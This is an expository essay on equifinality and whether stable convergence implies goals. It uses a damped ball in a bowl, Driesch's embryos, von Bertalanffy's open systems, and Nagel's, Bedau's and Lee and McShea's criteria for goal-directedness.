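# Equifinality without goals: attractor dynamics and the criteria that separate control from passive convergence

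## What is equifinality, and why does a ball in a bowl show it?

Equifinality means reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. The word comes from embryology. Hans Driesch used it in his Gifford Lectures of 1907, *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, to describe the processes by which damaged animals restore their form. In *General System Theory*, Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968) later gave it a mathematical basis and greatly broadened its use. People now apply it to growth, wound healing, memory and heating systems.

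Purposeful action often has this pattern. A commuter who finds one road closed takes another and still gets to work. But equifinality alone doesn't establish purpose, though some definitions lean that way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* gives one definition on which different initial conditions lead to similar effects, and another on which the behaviour is "oriented towards" certain final conditions. The first is safer because it leaves open whether anything directs the behaviour. It also covers a simple teaching example from Psych Web's *Equifinality*, in which a marble dropped into a round-bottomed bowl takes a different path each time and always comes to rest at the same spot.

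### The ball, with numbers

A ball rolls along one line through the centre of a bowl. Predicting its motion requires its distance x from the bottom and its velocity. Velocity matters because a ball passing a point at speed will move differently from a ball at rest there. These two numbers together are the ball's state, and the sequence of states over time is its trajectory. A fixed point is a state that does not change once the system is in it, such as the ball lying still at the bottom.

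Near the bottom, the motion obeys the equation

m x'' + c x' + k x = 0

where m is the mass, x' the velocity and x'' the acceleration. The constant c measures friction, and k measures how hard the slope pushes the ball back for each unit of distance from the bottom. Written as m x'' = −k x − c x', the equation has two forces in it. The slope's force always points towards the bottom, and friction always opposes the motion.

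Take a one-kilogram ball in a very shallow dish of thick oil, with c = 3 kilograms per second and k = 2 newtons per metre (values that keep the arithmetic easy). Trying a solution of the form e^(rt) gives r² + 3r + 2 = 0, so r is −1 or −2, and every possible motion has the form

x(t) = A e^(−t) + B e^(−2t)

with t in seconds. The start fixes A and B and nothing else. If someone releases the ball at rest 10 cm to the right of the bottom, A is 20 and B is −10. If the ball starts 4 cm to the left and is already moving right at 14 cm per second, A is 6 and B is −10.

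| Time (seconds) | Released at rest, 10 cm right | Moving right from 4 cm left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | −4 cm |
| 1 | 6.0 cm | 0.85 cm |
| 2 | 2.5 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 5 | 0.13 cm | 0.04 cm |
| 10 | 0.0009 cm | 0.0003 cm |

The routes differ in length, and only one crosses the bottom. The ball released at rest approaches slowly from the right, while the moving ball crosses after half a second, goes 0.9 cm up the other side and comes back. Both end at x = 0 because both exponentials decay to zero for any A and B.

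A small push makes no lasting difference either. If a tap gives the resting ball a speed of u cm per second, the ball moves u/4 cm from the centre in about 0.7 seconds and then slides back. A tap of 20 cm per second, for example, moves it 5 cm. If the dish has a rim 30 cm from the centre, a tap of 120 cm per second just carries the ball to the rim, and a harder one sends it over the edge and onto the floor. It comes to rest there, and nothing returns it to the dish.

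The bottom of the dish is an attractor, which is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from all nearby states. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up there. A state includes the ball's velocity as well as its position, so a ball right at the centre is outside the basin if it is moving outwards fast enough. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A ball balanced exactly on the crest of the rim would also stay where it is, but after the slightest nudge it would roll away and not return.

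### What friction does

Without friction (c = 0), the system is no longer equifinal. A ball released at 10 cm keeps swinging between 10 cm on one side and 10 cm on the other every 4.4 seconds, and a ball released at 4 cm keeps swinging between 4 cm on each side. The slope still pushes both balls towards the bottom, but neither settles there. The width of a single swing shows how far out the ball started.

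The ball's energy explains the difference. It is the sum of the energy of motion, ½mv², and the energy of height, ½kx². By the equation of motion, this sum changes at the rate −cv², so it stays constant without friction but falls whenever the ball moves with friction, until no energy is left and the ball stops.

The ball's energy goes into the oil as heat. The ball released at rest began with 10 thousandths of a joule, and the ball that was already moving began with 11.4. Once both have settled, they are in the same state, and the only remaining differences are in the oil's molecular motions and its temperature, which is very slightly higher in the second case. Strictly, the equation alone never removes the difference between the balls completely. After ten seconds they are still about 6 thousandths of a millimetre apart, and with perfect measurements one could run the equation backwards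 to find where each began. After twenty seconds the gap is about the width of an atom, and a few seconds later it is smaller than the jitter that the oil's molecules give the ball.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, generalises this account. If many starting states lead to one final state, nobody can tell from the final state which start it came from. Because the underlying laws of physics are reversible, that information must have moved into something the observer does not track, such as heat. Samengo also argues that an observer can ascribe a goal to any system in which a broad set of starts narrows to a small set of ends. By that standard, the ball has a goal whenever an observer tracks the ball and ignores the oil. Samengo qualifies this by adding that observers tend not to ascribe goals when the source of the order is obvious, as the slope of a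 bowl is. The account of where the information goes is sound whether or not one accepts the step from convergence to goals.

### Driesch's embryos

In the 1890s, embryos seemed to raise a philosophical problem that a ball in a bowl did not. August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux held that the nucleus of the fertilised egg contains an elaborate structure, and that cell division distributes its parts so that each cell gets what it needs to form its own part of the body. Roux's evidence came from an 1888 experiment in which he killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo.

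Driesch agreed with Roux and set out in 1891 to confirm the result on sea urchins. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, he put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little sea water and shook them hard for about five minutes. This separated only about ten cells each time, so he repeated it until he had about fifty. Thirty of them survived the first divisions.

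At first the cells did what Roux's theory predicted. Each divided as if it were still half of a pair and built up a hemisphere. On the first evening Driesch noticed that the hemisphere's edge was bending inwards, and by morning a small complete sphere was swimming in the dish. He still expected half a gut the next day, but he found a small whole embryo, which became a small whole larva. He later got complete larvae from a single cell of the four-cell stage, and from three of those four cells together.

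Driesch then changed the route of development but not the amount of material. He pressed eggs between glass plates, which forced the cells to divide side by side in one flat layer. *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification* (Oxford University Press) explains that if the nuclei carry the instructions, changing how the divisions distribute them ought to deform the embryo. A normal eight-celled embryo has two rings of four cells, but Driesch's had a single plate of eight, so the nuclei had quite different neighbours. When he released the pressure, these embryos also grew into normal larvae.

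So the sea urchin reaches the same end from different starts and by different routes. Driesch wrote that what a cell becomes depends on the size of the fragment it belongs to, its position in that fragment, and a constant, E, which stands for the proportions of the normal animal. He could vary the size and position at will, but he still had to explain E. He argued that an outside stimulus could not supply it, because nothing outside the fragment marks where each organ should go. Nor could a chemical compound that directed growth by breaking down, because the first round of growth would use it up, whereas a lost part can regrow several times from the same place. He also ruled out any machine inside the embryo. He concluded that E was a non-physical agent, which he named entelechy, and he regarded his 1899 book as a proof of vitalism, the doctrine that physics and chemistry cannot account for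 life.

### Von Bertalanffy's reply

Von Bertalanffy thought that Driesch's argument by elimination had missed one alternative. A living thing is an open system, which means that it continually takes in material and gives it off. Some open systems reach a steady state, in which the amounts stay constant although material keeps flowing through, and that steady state does not depend on how the system began.

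His simplest case has one substance. Let Q be the amount present, E the amount that flows in per unit of time (no relation to Driesch's E), and k the fraction that reacts and leaves per unit of time. Then

dQ/dt = E − kQ

and, from a starting amount Q₀,

Q(t) = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k) e^(−kt).

If 6 grams flow in every hour and the rate of loss is 0.5 per hour, the amount in the tank tends to 6/0.5 = 12 grams. A tank that starts empty holds 10.4 grams after four hours and 11.97 after twelve. A tank that starts with 30 grams holds 14.4 grams after four hours and 12.04 after twelve. If someone then scoops out 5 grams, the amount climbs back toward 12. That level is the ratio of the two rates, where outflow equals inflow, and nothing in the tank stores the number.

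Von Bertalanffy also explained that such systems seem to aim at something because of how their equations are written. When the equation is rewritten in terms of the distance from the steady state, the rate of change becomes −k times that distance, so the future seems to govern the present. But this changes only the notation, because finding the steady state requires the original equation, which contains only present amounts and rates. The ball's equation already has this form, because x is the distance from where the ball will finish.

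His equations give what he called an explanation in principle. They show that a system can reach the same final state from different starting conditions without breaking any physical law. This refutes Driesch's proof, which needed equifinality to be physically impossible. The equations don't show that embryos work like the tank, and he did not claim to have explained the sea urchin. Embryologists would still have to find the actual processes by experiment.

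Von Bertalanffy contrasted open systems with closed ones, which no material enters or leaves, and he wrote that any change in a closed system's initial conditions changes its final state. No material enters or leaves the dish, so it is unclear whether the ball belongs in the same class.

It does, as his own proof shows. In a closed system some total, such as mass or energy, stays fixed. If a different start changes that total, at least one of the final quantities must change too. In a sealed flask where substance A turns into B and back at equal rates, ten grams of A end as five grams of each, and twenty grams end as ten of each. The proof establishes that a closed system cannot be equifinal in *all* its quantities. The ball, the dish and the oil together follow that rule, because the oil ends up warmer after one start than after the other. But the ball's position and velocity do converge,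 and von Bertalanffy's definition expressly allows a system to be equifinal in only some of its elements. His stock example of a closed system, the planets in their orbits, resembles the frictionless ball, which is not equifinal at all.

So the ball needs somewhere to lose energy, but it does not need a flow of material. The two cases do differ in what they need to remain at the end state. If the inflow stops, the tank's 12 grams drain away, whereas the ball stays at the bottom with no supply of anything. This difference does not affect whether different starts lead to the same end state.

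### A thermostat beside the ball

Psych Web discusses the marble alongside a furnace with a thermostat, which brings a house to the same temperature whatever the weather outside. The furnace is part of a feedback controller, a loop with identifiable parts. A sensor measures the room temperature. The dial sets a reference value, or setpoint, say 20 degrees. A comparator subtracts the reading from the setpoint, so a reading of 17 gives a shortfall of 3 degrees, which switches on the furnace. The furnace warms the room, the sensor detects the change, and the loop repeats until the shortfall is gone. The room temperature is the controlled variable, and an open window on a cold day is a disturbance, an outside influence that the furnace counteracts.

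Both systems end in the same place from many starts and recover from a push, but convergence alone does not establish that a system has a reference state, or setpoint, because the ball converges without one. Cooke Davies (2025), in *Two Separate Streams*, explicitly explains equifinality as the work of regulatory systems that "maintain coherence with reference states, navigating toward them across varying conditions". That may be true of his example, a growing child, but the child's convergence cannot establish it. Von Bertalanffy distinguished feedback from the basic regulations of an embryo. He wrote that feedback presupposes a special arrangement of parts, while the embryo's basic regulations come from the interplay of processes, with feedback mechanisms added later. He distinguished both from true purposiveness, in which foresight of the goal directs the action.

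We cannot tell from the ball's path what, if anything, the thermostat has that the ball lacks. If the ball were on a flat tray of the same oil, a motor could measure its position, compare it with zero and push it with a force of −kx. The ball would then follow exactly the same curves as it does in the dish.

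## Do persistence and plasticity show that a system has a goal?

From the 1940s to the 1970s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define a goal without referring to minds or the future. Explaining a falcon's dive by the mouse it is about to catch seems to put the cause after the effect, and an explanation based on what the falcon wants can't extend to a kidney or a torpedo. They proposed that a system has a goal when it behaves in a certain pattern, or when the arrangement of its parts produces that pattern. They settled on a pattern that combines plasticity and persistence, but a ball in a bowl has both of these features too.

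### Purpose as negative feedback

The discussion began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It set out to classify behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a system's current state and its goal.

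"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleological behaviour in stages. An object's behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the difference between the object's present state and the final state governs what it does next. A snake strikes too fast for feedback to guide the movement, so the paper classes the strike as purposeful without feedback, although it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to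 require feedback.

The ball in the dish is hard to exclude from the class of systems with goals. Its energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side, which suggests passive behaviour. But an active object may run on energy it stored earlier, and a ball that has sat on a ledge since last week seems to fit that description. The feedback requirement doesn't clearly exclude the ball either, because the force on it, −kx, depends at every moment on its distance from the final state. The authors could reply that feedback needs signals from the goal and that the bottom of the dish sends none. But they define an input as any outside event that modifies the object in any manner. The slope's push does that, and like an error signal it is zero at the bottom and grows with distance. Distinguishing a signal from a push requires examining the object's structure, which their method leaves out.

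Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the account makes too many things purposeful. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The word "correlation" doesn't make the account more selective, because the 1943 paper leaves it undefined and in ordinary use it means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A stone that rolls into a ditch ends up in a definite spatial relation to the ditch. Taylor also offered an equivalent definition of negative feedback, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act indirectly on the object to oppose that behaviour. Only the word "indirectly" excludes a ball climbing the side of a bowl, since the ball reaches a steeper slope that pushes it back harder.

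In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in reply that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. But Taylor had the better case on the breadth of "purposeful", and the 1943 paper had already conceded that its definition was vague. It relied on feedback to make the definition precise, which works only if feedback can be defined more tightly than as a force that depends on distance.

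### Directive correlation, plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a more exact notion, directive correlation. When a gun tracks an aircraft, the aircraft's current course affects both where the aircraft will be a few seconds later and, through the tracking gear, where the gun will point. For each position of the aircraft, one direction of the gun gives a hit. If the course had been different, the position and the direction would both have been different, but they would still have matched. A response is directively correlated with a circumstance when both depend on the same earlier event and, across a range of variations in that event, they stay matched in the way that brings about the outcome. It must also be physically possible for the gun to point elsewhere, since otherwise the match would not be an achievement.

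R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) emphasised plasticity, which Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) summarises as movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in a 1977 paper. He wanted an account that would cover a tadpole turning into a frog. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) reports that Nagel saw nothing in the tadpole's genetic material that resembles a desire or a belief. Nagel also declined to define goal-directed processes by the genetic programme behind them, mainly because people recognise such processes without seeing a programme. Okasha replies that how we recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing. He is right, and his point removes one of Nagel's reasons for wanting a behavioural definition, though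 the definition might still be correct.

In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) defines both criteria. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. Plasticity is thus equifinality as a property of one system. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if it responds to disturbances within a certain range by making compensatory changes that keep it on its causal path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes.

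Nagel's main example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In his simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks and the level rises, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly. If the animal sweats and the level falls, both rates change the other way. The system is plastic because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below, with varying contributions from the two organs. It is persistent because the rates change in the direction and by the amount needed to offset the drinking or sweating, as long as nothing breaks down.

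The two criteria are also hard to apply to goals that a system never reaches. Tugby discusses a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches by a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat reaches no outcome, so its actual behaviour can't be plastic or persistent with respect to catching a mouse, and the crouching would fit an interest in birds just as well. One could ask instead what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby argues that the straightforward versions of this repair either face counterexamples or become vacuous. The repair also doesn't exclude the ball, because a ball that nobody ever touches would still return if pushed.

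### The equilibrium problem

Many systems that settle into a steady state or a state of rest meet both criteria, although hardly anyone thinks they have goals. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding them the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent unless a push sends it over the rim, and the blood system has limits too. A damped pendulum ends up hanging straight down from any starting angle, and returns to that position after a gust of wind.

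Bedau also counts a frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is its steady swinging. That example fails because a gust permanently changes the width of the swing, as with the frictionless ball. But the damped cases are enough to make the point.

The marble arguably makes no "compensatory changes", since Okasha describes persistence as the result of internal adjustments and nothing inside the marble changes when someone pushes it. But the slope's force on the marble does change, and this brings it back. Requiring some part of the system to adjust adds a condition about the mechanism to one about the pattern of behaviour. Nagel accepted that plasticity and persistence, as they stood, applied to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

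Nagel refused to accept the result that marbles have goals, because the term would then apply to almost every process and be useless for telling them apart. Bedau adds that accepting it would mean attributing the wrong goal to a faulty system. For instance, a broken thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal.

Bedau rejects the view that a stable system has a goal only when people take an interest in its end state, because goal-directed systems would then depend on the existence of humans, and because undiscovered organisms surely have goals that interest nobody. People's interest also isn't enough to give a system a goal, since the marble doesn't gain one when a child cares whether it returns.

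### Nagel's repair

Nagel added a condition, adapted from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal". This means that, within certain limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. He wanted to exclude cases where simple physical law fixes the response, as it seems to for a marble on a slope. But he did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau considers six versions of the condition, including a related one from another philosopher, and argues that each fails.

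On the plainest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes the simple pendulum and the marble, but slightly more complicated versions of them still satisfy it. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature, two independent variables, gravity and temperature, affect its motion. If the pendulum hangs from a balloon, air pressure changes its altitude and therefore the pull of gravity. Neither change gives the system a goal. These counterexamples succeed, but Bedau probably concedes too much in letting the reading exclude the plain marble. The marble's state already includes two variables, position and velocity, and any position within the bowl is compatible with many velocities. If those count as governing variables, the condition admits the marble too.

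Perhaps only the restoring forces need to be independent, and there must be at least two of them. This condition excludes the rubber and balloon pendulums, which only gravity brings back, and still includes the kidneys and muscles. But it also includes Bedau's counterexample, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the lowest point, yet nobody would say that the magnet gives the pendulum a goal.

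Nagel's independence condition can't separate the magnetic pendulum from his example of the kidneys and muscles, which regulate the body's water. On a strict reading, two sources are independent only if someone who knows what one is doing can't work out what the other is doing. The pendulum fails this test, and Bedau's counterexample with it, because with the magnet fixed in place, the bob's position determines both the sideways pull of gravity and the pull of the magnet. The kidneys and muscles fail too, because in Nagel's simplified account both respond to the water level, so someone who knows one rate can work out the other. If independence means only that someone could change one source without changing the other, say by swapping the magnet for a stronger one, then both systems pass. The condition also excludes systems that have only one means of correction, such as a house with a furnace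 and no cooling.

Bedau next supposes that the restoring variables must be independent but coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism don't work together in any interesting way. But it also excludes the kidneys and muscles. Each organ responds to the water in the blood and neither responds directly to the other, so they are no more coordinated than the two forces on the bob. The condition is therefore too narrow. Bedau says that it is also too broad, but leaves the argument to another paper. The condition is too narrow for Nagel's simplified example, but whether it is too narrow for a real mammal depends on how the nervous system and hormones link the organs, which Bedau does not discuss.

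A different reading requires the deflecting variables, which push the system away from its end state, to be independent of the restoring variables, which bring it back. Bedau says that this excludes every pendulum discussed so far, because their deflecting and restoring forces are balanced. It also excludes most systems that have goals, because persistence amounts to balancing a disturbance with an equal and opposite response. For example, a healthy animal's kidneys are useful because their rate depends on how much the animal has drunk.

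The conclusion is right, but the balance does not hold from moment to moment as Bedau claims. In the shallow dish, where k is 2 newtons per metre, a steady push of 0.1 newtons holds the ball 5 cm from the centre, where the slope's force equals the push. After a brief tap, no push remains for the slope's force to balance, and if the forces were always equal, a displaced ball at rest would never start back. Blood behaves similarly, because an animal can drink in a minute what its kidneys take much longer to remove. Nagel's wording requires the condition to be applied at a single moment. At that moment, the finger's push is compatible with any position of the ball, and the rate of drinking is compatible with any rate of removal by the kidneys, so both systems meet the condition. Over a longer period, both fail it because the disturbance and the response are connected.

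### Must the system itself bring about the balance?

Nagel revised the condition in 1977 after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He now required the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Only the linkage ties the two together. If a law of nature did so, Nagel wrote, the engine and governor would no longer count as goal-directed.

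This revised condition is Nagel's best attempt, because it allows disturbance and response to match in a healthy animal as long as the match comes from the way the animal is built. Bedau replies that if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns when pushed, so the balance between deflecting and restoring forces also came from the way the system was built. The marble and its bowl therefore meet the condition, which is too broad because it counts a system that has no goal.

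As it stands, Bedau's marble example is weaker than it looks. Nagel's definition of independence requires that any value of one variable be compatible with any value of the other. Unhitching a governor meets this requirement, because the engine can then run at any speed with the arms at any spread. But after someone shatters the bowl and leaves the marble on a flat table, the restoring force has only one value, zero, wherever the marble lies. A defender of Nagel's account could fairly say that Bedau has removed the restoring force without showing that it was independent of the marble's position.

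Bending the bowl works better than breaking it. If the surface is a flexible sheet on adjustable pegs, someone can make it tilt towards the centre, away from it or not at all at a point 5 cm to the right of the centre. The sideways force on a marble there will then point inwards, point outwards or vanish. The shape of the bowl, rather than gravity, ties a displacement to a particular restoring force, much as the linkage ties the engine's speed to the spread of the arms, so the marble and bowl meet Nagel's condition after all.

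Nagel could still point out that the governor is a second part whose own changing state makes the correction, whereas the bowl stays the same while the marble moves. Lee and McShea report that he objected to the ball on similar grounds, because it lacks an internal mechanism of several parts that respond to one another. If the condition requires such parts, a rigid bowl does not meet it.

Nagel's condition admits too much, even in a stricter form than the one Bedau attacked. Two identical open tanks joined by a pipe near the bottom satisfy it. When a valve in the pipe is shut, any water level in one tank is compatible with any level in the other. When the valve is open, the levels equalize. If both stand at 30 cm and someone pours enough into the first to raise it to 40, water flows until both stand at 35. The tanks reach equal levels from any start and recover from any such disturbance.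 Their levels respond to each other, and the match depends on the open pipe. Yet the tanks no more have equal levels as a goal than a marble has the bottom of a bowl as a goal. Some other condition must therefore distinguish the governor from the tanks.

### Would complexity help?

The last condition, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables must not be simple and direct. This seems to exclude the marble but not the kidneys, a guided missile or a woodpecker looking for grubs.

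Bedau replies by describing a more complicated pendulum. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon and swings above an electromagnet, and the whole device hangs from the bob of a second pendulum. He then places the device in a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature inside the chamber depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He says this is still a pendulum and still has no goal.

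Most of that complexity lies outside the connection between the bob's displacement and the pull that brings it back, which is about as direct as before. The traffic changes the length of the band, but not in response to the bob's movement. The waterfall keeps the magnet running whether or not the bob moves. (The balloon would also have no lift in a gravity-free chamber.) A simpler device illustrates Bedau's point better. A cord could run from a sliding block over fifty pulleys and through a series of levers to a weight, so that moving the block lifts the weight and the falling weight then pulls the block back to its stop. The connection is long and indirect, but the block still has no goal. Van Gulick's condition may also be too narrow. In a float valve, a rising float shuts off the water through a single lever, which is surely a simple connection. Yet someone who counts the Watt governor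 as goal-directed would have little reason to exclude the float valve.

Bedau concludes from these failures that the internal causal workings of a system don't determine whether it has a goal, and he proposes that its stable behaviour must also be of value to something. The failure of six conditions can't establish so general a claim, and he refers readers elsewhere for a general argument. In a note, he also sets aside accounts that define goals by internal structure, such as a negative feedback loop, and says only that analogous conclusions apply to them. But none of his pendulums contains a part that measures the bob's position and compares it with anything. His examples count against conditions on the number, independence and remoteness of variables, but they leave open whether a loop with a sensor and a comparator would be a better criterion.

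### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside and tried to measure the two properties in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. For persistence they count an entity's moves. If G of its N moves go towards the goal, and R is the fraction that would do so by chance given any walls nearby, then

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

On an open line, half of all random moves go towards the goal, so R is 0.5 and P is 2G/N − 1. A random walker scores 0, and an entity that never moves away from the goal scores 1.

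Plasticity needed more rethinking. In the one- and two-dimensional settings they consider, even a random walker reaches the goal eventually, so whether it gets there from different starts is a poor test. Lee and McShea ask how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and define plasticity as

Q = 1/S.

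An entity that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1.

Their first data came from *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction and swim again. Their straight runs are longer when the concentration is increasing. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half-second. In most of the channel persistence was about 0.04, so roughly 52 moves in 100 went up the gradient. To measure plasticity, they drew an imaginary goal line across the channel. Moving the line nearer the high-concentration end raised the slope from 1.40 to 1.99 and lowered plasticity from 0.71 to 0.50.

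In the second experiment, one human subject searched 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving a finger along a grid. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to about 30 cm. It was significantly higher within about 10 cm of the source, where the subject could feel the heat. Beyond that range it still stayed above chance on average, probably because the subject steered away from the edges and into unexplored parts of the plate. Path length grew 5.67 times as fast as starting distance, which gives a plasticity of 0.18. The grid accounts for a little of that growth, since Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but the finger could not move diagonally.

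Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the rise in persistence near the heat source is reasonable evidence that at least persistence does. They also conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, because the bacteria had low persistence with high plasticity and the human had the reverse. This evidence is weaker, and they warn that the two experiments are too different for a meaningful comparison of the species.

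The bacterial measurements are also hard to reconcile with each other. An entity that takes equal steps along a line, with the same bias everywhere, advances P steps on average per step taken. To cover a distance D it needs an average path of D/P, which makes Q equal to P. With a persistence of 0.04, the paths should be about 25 times the starting distance, but the measured slopes were 1.4 and 2. Longer runs up the gradient explain some of the gap. Selection probably explains much of the rest, because the slope calculation included only bacteria that reached the line during the recording, and those had mostly taken short paths. Lee and McShea acknowledge that short paths were more likely to enter the data but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope, whereas the equal-step calculation suggests there may be a large one.

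Lee and McShea say explicitly that no score on either measure can decide whether a system is goal-directed. The ball in thick oil, released at rest 10 cm from the centre, shows why a cut-off score would fail. The ball never moves away from the bottom, so its persistence is 1. Its path is exactly as long as its starting distance, so its plasticity is also 1. Both scores are higher than any they report for the bacteria, and the ball's plasticity is more than five times that of the person looking for the heat.

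## What must be added to stable behaviour to make a goal?

If a bacterium has a goal and a ball in a bowl does not, the bacterium must have something besides persistence and plasticity. Philosophers and scientists have suggested a benefit, a flow of energy, self-maintenance, an evolved program and the capacity to make mistakes. Others accept the ball as a very simple goal-directed system, or hold that goals depend on the observer.

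### A benefit to something

Bedau adds a requirement of value, so that a system that restores an equilibrium has a goal only if doing so is good for something. The ball doesn't meet this requirement. Water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, such as survival, which don't depend on what anyone else wants from the plant. A bathtub vortex also needs a steady supply of water, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

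To support this, Bedau imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble rolls exactly as it would in a bowl on a table, yet the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau rejects the objection that the larger, more complicated system around the bowl makes the difference and the benefit is irrelevant. A solar system is also large and complicated, he replies, and a simple equilibrium system inside it gains no goal.

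The solar system is a poor comparison because, unlike the creature, it has nothing that benefits and nothing that senses the marble and responds. A creature that uses the organ to stay upright must sense and respond, and this may be what gives it the goal. A better test would be a case with a benefit but no sensing. If wind nudges an egg in an unattended nest, the egg rolls back to the middle. This is good for the embryo, but the egg and nest seem no more goal-directed than the marble and bowl. The example is consistent with Bedau's claim that value is at least part of what equilibrium systems lack, but the rest still has to be identified.

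Bedau also leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices don't. If that theory derives a thing's interests from its natural ends, then goals and interests are each defined in terms of the other. Bedau answers that other theories of value are available, and that even a circular pair of theories could help explain how the two concepts are connected. That's fair, but a circular pair couldn't settle a disputed case such as the vortex.

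### A flow of energy

Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* identifies a goal with an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium. At equilibrium, no differences in temperature, pressure or concentration remain to drive a flow. A system far from equilibrium keeps its state only while energy or material passes through it, as a warm animal does in a cold room. A ball at the bottom of a bowl stays there without such a supply, so by this definition it has no goal.

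This condition excludes the ball but admits von Bertalanffy's tank, which needs a constant inflow. It also seems to admit whirlpools and candle flames. A flame leans over in a draught and straightens up afterwards, but a harder puff pushes it out of its basin of attraction. McShea (2023) reports in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency. That could exclude the flame and the tank, but the distinction would then depend on autonomy, which needs its own definition.

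Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, try to build goal-directed systems from networks of chemical reactions. They use a mathematical theory of when such a network maintains itself, which roughly means that its reactions replace each substance at least as fast as they use it up. They choose this approach because sets of molecules that only speed up one another's production tend to be unstable and depend heavily on their surroundings.

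The energy condition may also exclude too much. In some computer simulations, such as Lenia, patterns hold their shape although the rules contain nothing that corresponds to energy. If such a pattern ever had a goal, the condition would exclude it for a reason unrelated to its behaviour. Counting the electricity that runs the computer would not help, because simulating a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also uses electricity.

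### Processes that keep each other going

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that an energy flow isn't enough to make a goal. They call a process terminal if it runs by itself until some quantity reaches its maximum or minimum, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea or a thrown object lands. The ball's descent fits this description. They also class whirlpools and the convection cells in heated oil as terminal, because these patterns run down the energy differences that drive them. The energy source and the material give such a pattern its form, and nothing in the pattern preserves that form. A target-directed process, by contrast, stops at a state determined by conditions inside the system.

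They illustrate this with a hypothetical molecular system, the autogen. Two catalysts, A and B, each speed up the production of the other from raw materials. On its own, this reaction would accelerate, then die away as the materials ran out or the catalysts drifted apart. But it also produces a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, like the protein coat of a virus. Shell-building on its own would stop too, once it had used up the loose shell molecules nearby. When the two processes are combined, the reaction keeps supplying shell molecules, so shells form most readily where the catalysts are most active. A finished shell holds the catalysts together and cuts them off from the remaining raw materials. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, the reaction restarts and continues until one or more shells close.

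A sceptic could call the autogen's closed state one more attractor, because the system reaches it from many broken starting states. Deacon and García-Valdecasas would reply that the autogen stops while it could still react further. But a ball in a dish on a table also stops before it reaches the floor, so stopping early doesn't distinguish the autogen. The difference is that the autogen makes its own shell, whereas a potter made the dish. The autogen also doesn't need a flow of energy to stay closed, so that state is hard to describe as one of Heylighen's attractors.

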